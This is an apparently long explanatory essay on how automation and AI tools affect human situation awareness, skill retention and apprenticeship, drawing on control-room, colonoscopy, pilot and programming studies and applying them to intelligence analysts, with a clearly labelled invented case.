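
Jamieson and Skraaning also published their own data in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews tested a plant's pressure-relief system in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. They followed the test procedures using a computer system with four versions, from fully manual to highly automated. During the tests, a valve stuck open.

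The crews handled the stuck valve about equally well with every version. Their situation awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) put it at 0.30 in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, on a scale where 1 would mean that automation explained all the variation left after allowing for other factors. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with the more automated versions and rated their cooperation with the software lower.

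The same slides describe a 2009 study in which software took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. An expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of the plant, and the researchers also searched test scores, video and interviews for signs of trouble. Specialists then examined 17 episodes in which operators had probably been out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected loss of performance did not occur. However, the researchers also varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios, so it is hard to tell what kept the crews aware of what the plant was doing.

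Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2019 experiment had not properly tested their claim. They made five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the software that guided the crews through the procedures did not. Better guidance might well help people to deal with a broken valve.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators which measurements were important. It did not ask what those measurements were at the time.
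- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of being out of the loop.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews gained in normal conditions what they lost in a failure.

The criticism of the awareness test matters most here. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Knowing what is important comes from training and lasts for years, while knowledge of the valve's current position may be out of date within a minute. If the test mainly measured what crews had learned in training, higher scores don't show that they knew more about the current state of the plant. An analyst could likewise score well on a test about which people at the port matter without knowing what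 any of them had said since March.

The objection about the valve is weaker. Software often goes wrong because something has changed in the equipment it depends on, and operators have to cope whatever the cause. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so the later ones can't have been much of a surprise.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and kept their conclusion, warning designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators and call the question open. They add that reports on aviation accidents often name a loss of awareness as a possible cause. The second mate in Strauch's cruise ship accident, who took over without knowing the settings, was a working professional. Such accidents show that professionals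 can lose awareness, but not how often they do.

Some other research on skilled work supports Jamieson and Skraaning. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people's workload on a complex control task fell as automation increased, including during disruptions. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. But a disruption is different from a software failure, and automation that handles the disruption will make everyone's results more alike.

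The students' results probably exaggerate the risk to experienced crews, but nobody has yet shown that experienced crews escape it. Analysts resemble the crews in their training and in having colleagues to consult. But a crew in a control room has displays of the plant's current state and can look up the position of a valve in seconds, whereas analysts have no display of what a foreign officer is planning. Their picture of the situation exists mostly in people's heads and notes, so they probably lose more by being out of the loop.

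### The analyst's version

None of these experiments asked people to learn a subject by reading, which analysts do for much of their day. Edmondson's essay on digital platforms that reward speed is closer to their work, though it is an argument, not an experiment. He says these platforms have clearly sped up the work, but that it is harder to see how they unintentionally harm the way an analyst forms a judgment.

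He describes the problem as a selection effect. Suppose two analysts cover the same port. One reads the summaries and publishes a clear paragraph every day. The other reads the calls and publishes twice a week, sometimes only to say that the evidence is unclear. A system that counts and circulates finished paragraphs will favour the first analyst. The second may gradually adopt the first's habits or move to another job, even though no manager decided that people should stop reading the calls.

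The students in Endsley's study lost track of the situation because the software did the task for them. In Edmondson's account, analysts could lose track even while doing the task themselves, because they no longer have time to do it thoroughly. If both are right, an agency can't solve the problem just by leaving the final judgment to a person. An analyst who has twenty minutes to reach a conclusion from summaries is making the decision, as Wickens and colleagues would want, but has little to base it on.

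Edmondson's remedy is to make what he calls "posture choice" explicit. This presumably means that analysts should say whether they are giving a quick reading or a considered judgment. A colleague who later has to take over would then at least know when nobody has studied the subject closely for some time.

The research on automation can't settle how much less people learn from a summary than from the original material. Its best explanation, passive processing, implies that the loss should depend on what readers do. Someone who reads a summary to check their own theory, and goes back to the calls when something doesn't fit, is processing it actively. The comparison also depends on what analysts would do without summaries, since few could read all the originals.

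### An invented case: the brigade that went quiet

This case and its numbers are invented. An intelligence agency intercepts about 40 radio calls a day from an artillery brigade stationed near a disputed border. Engineers trained the triage model on calls that analysts had found useful, so it ranks calls with military vocabulary and known call signs highly. It flags about 12 of the brigade's calls on a normal day. The analyst who covers the brigade is fluent in the language and has followed this army for ten years, but for the past six months they have mostly read a daily machine summary.

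One Monday, the officers start using civilian mobile phones and talking as if they worked for a haulage company. They call guns lorries and shells cement. The agency still intercepts the calls, but the model ranks them with thousands of ordinary business calls and discards them. It now flags only two calls a day from the brigade. According to the summary, the brigade finished an exercise on Friday and its activity is low.

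Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding what state things are in, and the analyst faces both.

An analyst could tell from a simple count that something had changed. If the model still flagged 12 calls a day on average, and the calls were independent of one another, it would flag two or fewer on only about one day in 2,000. But the analyst couldn't tell from the count why the number fell. Troops often rest after an exercise, and a resting brigade makes fewer calls. The analyst might reasonably think there is a 90% chance that the brigade is resting and a 10% chance that it has changed how it communicates.

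One more fact could reverse this judgment. The brigade's supply officer rings a fuel depot every Thursday, even when the troops are resting, and the model has always flagged the call. This Thursday it doesn't appear. If the brigade were only resting, there would be perhaps a 5% chance of this. If the officers had moved to other phones, the chance would be about 95%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they have changed how they communicate is now

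(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

or 68%. An analyst who had been reading the calls would probably notice the missing one and become suspicious that day. The summaries had mentioned it, if at all, as routine supply traffic. An analyst who had read only those would not know that there was a call to miss, and would still think the brigade was probably resting.

To take over, the analyst has to find the brigade's new calls among the 5,000 business calls that the agency intercepts in the district each day. At two minutes a call, checking one day's calls would take about 167 hours. But the brigade still needs fuel, so somebody must still be ringing the depot. If the depot receives 60 calls a day, the analyst can listen to all of Thursday's in two hours and may recognise the supply officer's voice. If so, the analyst can use his new number to find the people he talks to and begin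 to work out the code words.

| What the analyst needs to know | What it is for | Would the daily summary have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many calls the model usually flags | Noticing | Only if someone had designed it to include the count |
| That the exercise ended on Friday | Noticing | Yes |
| That the model relies on military words and known call signs | Noticing | No |
| That the supply officer rings the depot every Thursday | Both | Probably not, because the call was routine |
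| What the supply officer sounds like | Taking over | No |
| Which questions about the brigade were still open | Taking over | Only those that someone had asked it to follow |
| Which commanders are relying on the report that the brigade is resting | Taking over | No |

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still make a mistaken first explanation harder to give up. This summary would have been most reliable on the fact that the exercise had ended, which was true but pointed to the wrong explanation. Operators of the Marshall pipeline had a similar problem, because gaps between stretches of oil were a real and familiar cause of the alarms they saw.

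Some items in the table are matters of training or skill rather than current knowledge. An agency could teach the analyst how the model ranks calls in one afternoon of training. The analyst's fluency and long experience of the army are skills, which the case assumes are intact. With those skills, the analyst could eventually recover the current knowledge by going back through six months of stored calls. At 12 flagged calls a day, that is roughly 2,200 calls and about 73 hours of listening, or two working weeks. The delay does no harm if the brigade is resting, but it may be too long if the brigade is moving its guns to the border.

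The analyst doesn't have to remember all of this alone. A colleague who covers fuel supplies may know about the Thursday call, and a linguist may know the officer's voice. A five-minute conversation with either could save days of listening, if that person has been reading or hearing the original calls rather than summaries.

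## Do experienced analysts lose skill when the software does the routine work?

In the invented brigade case, the analyst still spoke the language fluently and understood the army after six months of reading summaries. Over several years, an analyst may lose these abilities through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Reviewing old calls won't be enough for an analyst who has lost the skill to judge them.

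Loss of skill is usually hard to see while the software is running, because the results stay good. To measure it, researchers have to switch the software off and compare people's work with what they could do before they had it. Researchers have tested doctors and airline pilots this way.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

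Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to adjust.

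The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

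On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. The software therefore looks useful compared with the AI-free days around it, but useless or worse compared with the months before anyone had it, though that second difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been working with it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI in each trial. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake if it measured the value of its triage software by switching it off for a week, because analysts might do badly that week partly because they had come to rely on it.

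### Lost skill or changed habits

Much else changed at the Polish centres that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. The study has no record of how long they spent looking, so nobody can check whether they rushed. The patients may also have differed, since the later group was slightly younger and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

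Some of the detailed results are odd. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which would also happen if their autumn rates had been high by chance. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors, a difference that lack of practice doesn't obviously explain.

A more basic reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas is that they kept looking for them without AI. They did 648 examinations without it in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. It would be surprising if doing a fifth fewer eroded 28 years of experience in three months. Osmani wonders whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment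 in which doctors' eyes moved around the picture less when AI was marking polyps.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a kinder interpretation that they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to the rest, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Supporters of triage software hope for something similar from analysts. The Polish figures can't settle whether it happened there. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which would fit doctors missing mostly the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas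 were too rare for this to be a good test.

In their reply to that and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating". Brumfiel (2025) reported for NPR that one of them, Marcin Romańczyk, thinks the drop is real, although he admits there were many variables the researchers couldn't control. He also thinks the software makes him a better doctor.

The difference between a habit of waiting for flags and a loss of skill would matter most to an agency after the software fails. An analyst with the habit might recover in a day or two once told that no flags are coming, while one who can no longer follow a fast conversation in dialect needs months of practice. If the software fails without warning, though, both will miss the call it should have flagged.

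### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse.

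Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to the timing of the tests. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it. The effect may therefore disappear once the software is gone. That would fit the habit explanation better than the skill explanation.

The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance, though, because the trial had too few doctors to rule out a moderate decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the size of the Polish one. The software also made no measurable difference to these doctors while it was on, and some found its sound signal disturbing, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

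The timing explanation doesn't fit a Japanese study well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors kept moving between aided and unaided work, so by that explanation their unaided detection should have fallen. Instead, it kept improving among those who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived, and stayed about the same among the others. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

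A later letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors working without AI found more of the large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than double the rate of the AI group. However, the study did not assign patients at random, so more of the seriously ill may have been examined without AI. If the letter is right, the problem is what people look at while using the software, and a rising detection rate could hide it. Similarly, an analyst who worked through twice as many flags as before might be missing more of the important calls.

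*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In medicine, then, one study found a clear fall, which has several possible causes, and two found no fall. This evidence is enough to justify testing analysts without their software, but not telling them that they will lose a fifth of their ability in three months.

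### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and their job includes both physical and mental skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their mental skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had declined significantly.

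Pilots of automated airliners, by contrast, fly constantly but do little of the work themselves. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. Only two said they ever kept in practice by switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacons, which they would have to do without the flight computer.

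The pilots' control skills were mostly intact. When they flew the arrival entirely by hand, they left the assigned course once in 48 chances. They strayed from the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference could have been due to chance. The worst results came when the pilots mixed manual and automatic flight. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases while steering by hand with the other automation on, and in 2 of 32 with that automation off.

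The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but without the flight computer they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Clumsy handling hardly explains an error that large, so they had presumably lost track of what to do next. They also struggled to recognise faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. Casner told Inside Science that "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," which is close to how Bainbridge described the work.

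This is bad news for analysts, since almost all of their skill is mental. But the study also suggests that staying engaged may help. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether their thoughts were on the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand, and performance on the mental tasks was related to how much a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation does. An analyst who tries to guess the ranking before looking at it may likewise stay in better practice than one who just reads down the list. This is only a suggestion, because the study had just 16 pilots and the weaker ones may have been more inclined to daydream. Nobody had tested the pilots before they began to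 use automation, so the study also can't show how much skill they had lost.

Control skills do need some practice. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Recent practice predicted their performance significantly better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Casner's results don't necessarily contradict this, because his team counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet from the assigned altitude, and would have missed a modest loss of precision. In their subtitle, Haslbeck and Hörmann blame automation for eroding skill, but long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so they get few chances to land an aircraft by any method.

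If the same holds for analysts, an agency deciding who could take over should give more weight to how recently each of them worked without the software than to how long they have covered the region. An analyst with twenty years' experience who has read machine translations for the last five years could be a worse choice than a colleague with six years' experience who still listens to calls every day. This is only an analogy, since steering an aircraft towards a runway has little in common with following a conversation.

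Asking analysts whether they have lost skill would probably reveal little. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five fell below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. Analysts get less feedback than pilots, so they probably judge their own skill no better.

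### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Analysts' skill might fade because nobody was paying attention, or because a sensible manager decided that keeping it was not worth the money. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models the second possibility mathematically.

Suppose an analyst checks machine summaries for serious omissions with help from a second program, the checker. In the model, detection draws on three sources of evidence. One is the baseline, what a person without special training would notice. Another is the analyst's skill, and the third is the checker. If the three are independent, they combine as

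d′² = B + K + G

where d′ is sensitivity, as before, and B, K and G are the contributions of the baseline, the skill and the checker. The organisation tolerates false alarms on 5% of the sound summaries. The share of errors it catches is then

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ again turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability.

The better the checker, the fewer additional errors an analyst catches by becoming more skilled. With Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25, raising the analyst's skill from 2 to 3 would increase the share of errors caught from 44% to 56% without a checker, from 68% to 76% with a weak checker worth 2.25, and from 99.6% to 99.7% with an excellent one worth 16. The extra practice that prevents twelve misses per hundred errors without a checker prevents only about one per thousand with the excellent one. The practice costs the same in either case, so a manager who weighs its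 cost against the errors it prevents will pay for less of it when the checker is excellent.

The manager also knows that the checker will sometimes fail. In the illustration, it is not working a fifth of the time, and skill declines by 15% per period, which has no fixed length, unless practice or training restores it. Gan and Gan worked out how much practice and training an organisation would choose if it foresaw all this and bore the full loss from every missed error. They then let each organisation's checker fail after working well for a long time.

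| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Excellent | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the excellent checker has stopped routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers catch barely more errors than people with no special training, who would catch about 13%.

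This organisation has not made a mistake by its own standards, because over the long run, including the failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on when the important errors occur. If they are spread evenly, the excellent checker is clearly the better choice. But an intelligence agency has to worry that they will be concentrated during failures, since an adversary who knew the software was down would move the cargo then.

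The illustration is also optimistic because it assumes that the organisation bears all the harm it causes. With the middling checker, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%. Intelligence agencies are probably closer to this case, because the office that pays for language practice sees the cost every year, while the harm from a missed warning falls mostly on other people.

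The organisation with the excellent checker would have to spend about 15% more than its cheapest plan to keep enough skill in reserve to catch at least half of the errors at any moment. The other two would spend nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. Requiring this reserve is therefore most expensive where the software is best, much as Bainbridge expected of training.

### Where the model fits analysts badly

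Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, not as estimates from any real organisation. The direction of the result depends on skill and software being substitutes. In their equations, this holds whenever the working checker, supported only by the baseline, would catch at least half of the errors. But some tools make expertise more valuable. A program that finds every call mentioning the port's fuel depot is worth more to an analyst who knows why the depot matters, so an agency with such a tool would have a reason to keep more skill.

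The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. In the table, detection recovers because rebuilding starts at once, but after a silent failure nobody would start rebuilding. The organisation with the excellent checker would go on training as little as before, so by the same equations its detection rate would stay at 21.5% until someone noticed. The worst failures of triage software are silent, so detection may stay for months at the level the table gives for the first moment of failure.

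The model also depends on a person looking at each piece of work, but analysts don't look at every call the software discards. The 21.5% could at best apply to the few hundred discarded calls that an analyst has time to review.

One of the model's emergency measures has the same limit. If the reviewers lower their criterion during a failure and accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the excellent checker catches 50.6% of errors at the outset instead of 21.5%. But the reviewers also raise 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 harmless items instead of 500. An agency could handle this higher rate for a single port during one dangerous week, but hardly for its whole intake.

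### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

A manager who accepts a weak reserve and plans to retrain people only if the software fails can be left short of skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the job requires a skill of 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that has exactly enough skill when the failure begins will have 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. It falls short from the second period on, and training can't help until the fifth.

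To have enough throughout, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. More generally, if people keep a fraction q of their skill each period and training takes L periods to work, the skill needed at the start is

K ≥ K* / q^(L − 1)

where K* is the minimum the job requires. The reserve therefore grows with the time that training takes. Suppose, to invent some figures for the port, that a linguist who only reads machine translations loses 2% of their skill a month, and that a new linguist needs 18 months to become useful. The agency would have to begin with about 41% more skill than the minimum.

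The formula assumes that people keep losing skill during the failure. They might not, since checking everything by hand is practice, and the brigade analyst would probably have improved within a week or two of listening to fuel calls. The agency would also need less in reserve if the failure ended sooner or if an allied service lent some linguists before the cargo arrived.

Trainees who are partway through their course when the software fails also reduce the reserve an agency needs, but only if they have learned to do the work without the software.

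## How will new analysts learn if software does the entry-level work?

New analysts learn much of their trade through apprenticeship, doing the simpler tasks while experienced colleagues correct them. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of an automated system bring manual experience to the job. Today's recruits may never get that experience, because triage and drafting software can now do many of the simpler tasks.

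### What beginners learn from routine work

In *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, Hollock (2017) describes how US Air Force imagery analysts train and work. They spend more than a year learning to interpret still images from high-flying aircraft. On the operations floor, a more experienced airman gives them images one at a time. For each one, the analyst reads up on the place, looks through earlier intelligence about it, talks to colleagues and prepares a product for whoever asked for the image.

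Some of the same analysts watch live video from drones. They receive only a short certification for this, so they presumably learn much of the job by doing it. A drone may circle the same area for a whole shift while nothing significant happens, and the analyst has to know the area well enough to notice a change. Watching a village on many ordinary mornings teaches an analyst what is normal there, though Hollock doesn't present these dull hours as training. She also mentions software called SIGMA, which picks out significant activity so that analysts don't have to sift through the rest. Beginners who used it would skip most of the dull hours and miss whatever they would have learned from them.

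In the port example, a beginner's work might consist of four tasks.

| Task | What the beginner does | What it might teach |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Goes through the day's calls and passes on the few that matter | What ordinary calls sound like |
| Logging | Records who rang whom, when and about what | Who the people are and how they usually behave |
| Summarising | Reduces forty calls to a paragraph | What a summary loses |
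| Drafting | Writes a judgment for a senior colleague to correct | How strong a claim the evidence supports |

The lessons in the last column are inferences from the tasks, and some beginners could log calls for a year without learning much.

First reading is probably the best preparation for supervising triage software. The filter in the earlier example passes about 2,000 of every 100,000 items. A beginner who reads only those 2,000 sees very little ordinary traffic, because the filter selects items that look unusual. They may become good at sorting flagged calls without learning what a typical discarded call sounds like, and would then struggle to recognise one that the filter had wrongly discarded.

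New analysts learn from drafting mainly by having their drafts corrected. Pfaff warns that writing with AI may reduce the back-and-forth with mentors that helps junior analysts understand problems and develop judgment. Suppose a beginner writes that sanctions have delayed a ship's cargo. A mentor might ask how they know, and mention that the same ship was late last year, before the sanctions. If software writes the draft, the mentor can still correct it, but the beginner didn't make the mistake and may not remember the correction.

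Pfaff gives no data, but there is some from software engineering. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed offices and later ordered people back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were more likely to hire them away. The study concerns distance from mentors, not AI, but it suggests that losing everyday contact can slow learning even when people keep doing the same job.

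### Routine work as payment for training

Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, treats entry-level work as a way of paying for an education. Experts have tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, and beginners acquire it by working beside them. Beginners might gladly pay for this knowledge because it will raise their future earnings. But they have no savings, and a bank can't verify what they have learned or repossess it if they default. They can accept wages as low as zero, but beyond that they can offer an expert only their labour, which loses value when a machine can do the same work.

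Automating routine work can leave some beginners learning from less skilled linguists, even if no beginner loses a job. Suppose 12 new linguists are looking for jobs, and each senior linguist needs four of them for routine work. The beginners all want to work with the best, so the three best senior linguists train all 12. If software takes over half of the routine work, each senior linguist needs only two beginners, so the 12 are spread across the top six. All 12 still have jobs, but half of them now learn from the fourth-, fifth- and sixth-best linguists.

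Ide works out what this does over many generations. In his model, everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next, and novices end up exactly as skilled as their mentors. In the long run, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

1 + g = n^θ

where n is the number of novices each working expert needs. The exponent θ, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when the best experts are much better than the rest. If each expert trains more novices, the skills of the best spread faster.

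In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces n from 1.7 to 1.2, which lowers growth per generation from about 30% to about 10%. By his equations, output still jumps by 68% at first, because machines do the routine work better and because the novices top experts no longer need can work with other experts, so more experts produce. But output relative to what it would have been without automation then falls by 16% with each generation, and the gain is gone after three. At Ide's discount rate, and ignoring the cost of the machines, the combined income of all generations is more than a sixth lower than without automation.

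Experts adopt the machines anyway because they benefit now, while much of the loss falls on people who have not yet started work. Novices who lose a place with a top expert would pay to keep it if they could.

Ide also describes how software could have the opposite effect, by saving experts so much time that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. A senior linguist who used to cover one port with four beginners, and can now cover three ports with two beginners each, will train six instead of four.

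Software that does entry-level work can increase the number of beginners trained only if it saves senior staff a great deal of time. Suppose a senior linguist has 40 hours a week to supervise four beginners covering one port, and each beginner takes ten hours. Software replaces two of them and needs five hours of checking for each one it replaces. The port now takes 30 hours to supervise, so the linguist can cover a port and a third, with fewer than three beginners. Even if the software needed no checking, the linguist could cover only two ports, with four beginners in total. To train more than four, the linguist would have to save more than half the supervision time on each port when software does half the work. That might be possible if, say, the beginners' remaining work also became quicker to supervise.

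Technology can also create new work for beginners. Ide notes that spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to standardise and formulas to audit. Similarly, beginners at the port could compare machine translations with the original recordings, and they would probably learn from it.

Nobody has yet followed junior workers to see whether AI moves them to weaker mentors. The nearest evidence comes from recessions. Ide cites research by Oyer showing that economists who finished their doctorates when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. A first job can therefore have lasting effects, but these may not all come from weaker mentors, since weaker departments differ from stronger ones in other ways too.

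### When an apprenticeship stays worthwhile

An expert also has to think an apprentice is worth training. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo studied this in a 2025 model of one expert and one novice, which Ide summarises. In the model, the novice can't credibly promise to stay once trained, so the expert hands over knowledge gradually and benefits from the novice's work in the meantime.

AI affects this bargain in two opposing ways. It takes over entry-level tasks, which shortens the period when a novice's work is useful, so the expert gets less in return for teaching. But if AI also makes expertise more valuable, the novice has a stronger reason to stay and finish training. The apprenticeship can survive if the second effect is large enough.

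As a hypothetical example, suppose that training a linguist takes £60,000 of a senior colleague's time and that the trainee does routine work worth £30,000 a year. After three years, the employer is £30,000 ahead. If software halves the value of the routine work, the employer loses £15,000 on each trainee who leaves after three years, and breaks even only if the trainee stays for a fourth year at that reduced value. Trainees are more likely to stay if they still have something worth learning.

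### How well this fits a salaried government service

Government recruits don't exchange low-paid work for training, as Ide describes. The Air Force pays its imagery analysts throughout their year of courses, before they produce anything. An agency can also place a beginner with its best linguist even if the linguist doesn't need help. Because it may employ the beginner for decades, it can benefit from the skills it teaches. It could therefore keep training posts that a private firm would cut.

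An agency may not train beginners, because the office that gives up a senior linguist's time to teach them this year may not be the one that gains a skilled analyst in ten years. If managers have to justify every post by its output, a beginner whose work the software can do will look like a waste of money.

The problem of trainees leaving applies well to intelligence work. Hollock mentions the constant lure of well-paid civilian jobs for people with these skills. A contractor that hires a trained analyst benefits from the agency's training without paying for it, as companies did when they hired away the young engineers.

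Ide's worry about weaker mentors applies less well to intelligence agencies, because he assumes that everyone can see who the best experts are. Agencies seldom score analysts' judgments against events, so they may not know who theirs are. If they already assign beginners without regard to the mentor's skill, spreading beginners among more mentors would do little harm. It might even help, since each mentor would have fewer people to look after, a possibility Ide considers in an extension of his model. How much contact beginners have with any competent mentor may matter more than which mentor they get.

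The long-run growth figures shouldn't be taken literally for an agency either. They depend on a supply of ever more skilled experts with no upper limit, and on novices who learn everything their mentor knows.

### Learning to program with and without AI

In Ide's model, beginners learn simply by working beside an expert. In practice, learning may depend on how much of the work they do themselves. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the work, says in its summary that the question matters because people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

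The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the programmers could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer to either task. The others had only the written instructions and examples. Nobody could use AI in the quiz that followed, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read Trio code and find errors in it.

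The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how. This result is worrying for supervision because finding errors is a supervisor's most important task.

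The AI group wasn't measurably faster on average, though everyone in it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster, and the gap in quiz scores was even larger. But the people without AI lost time on basic Python problems unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about these for the main experiment.

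Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
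| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

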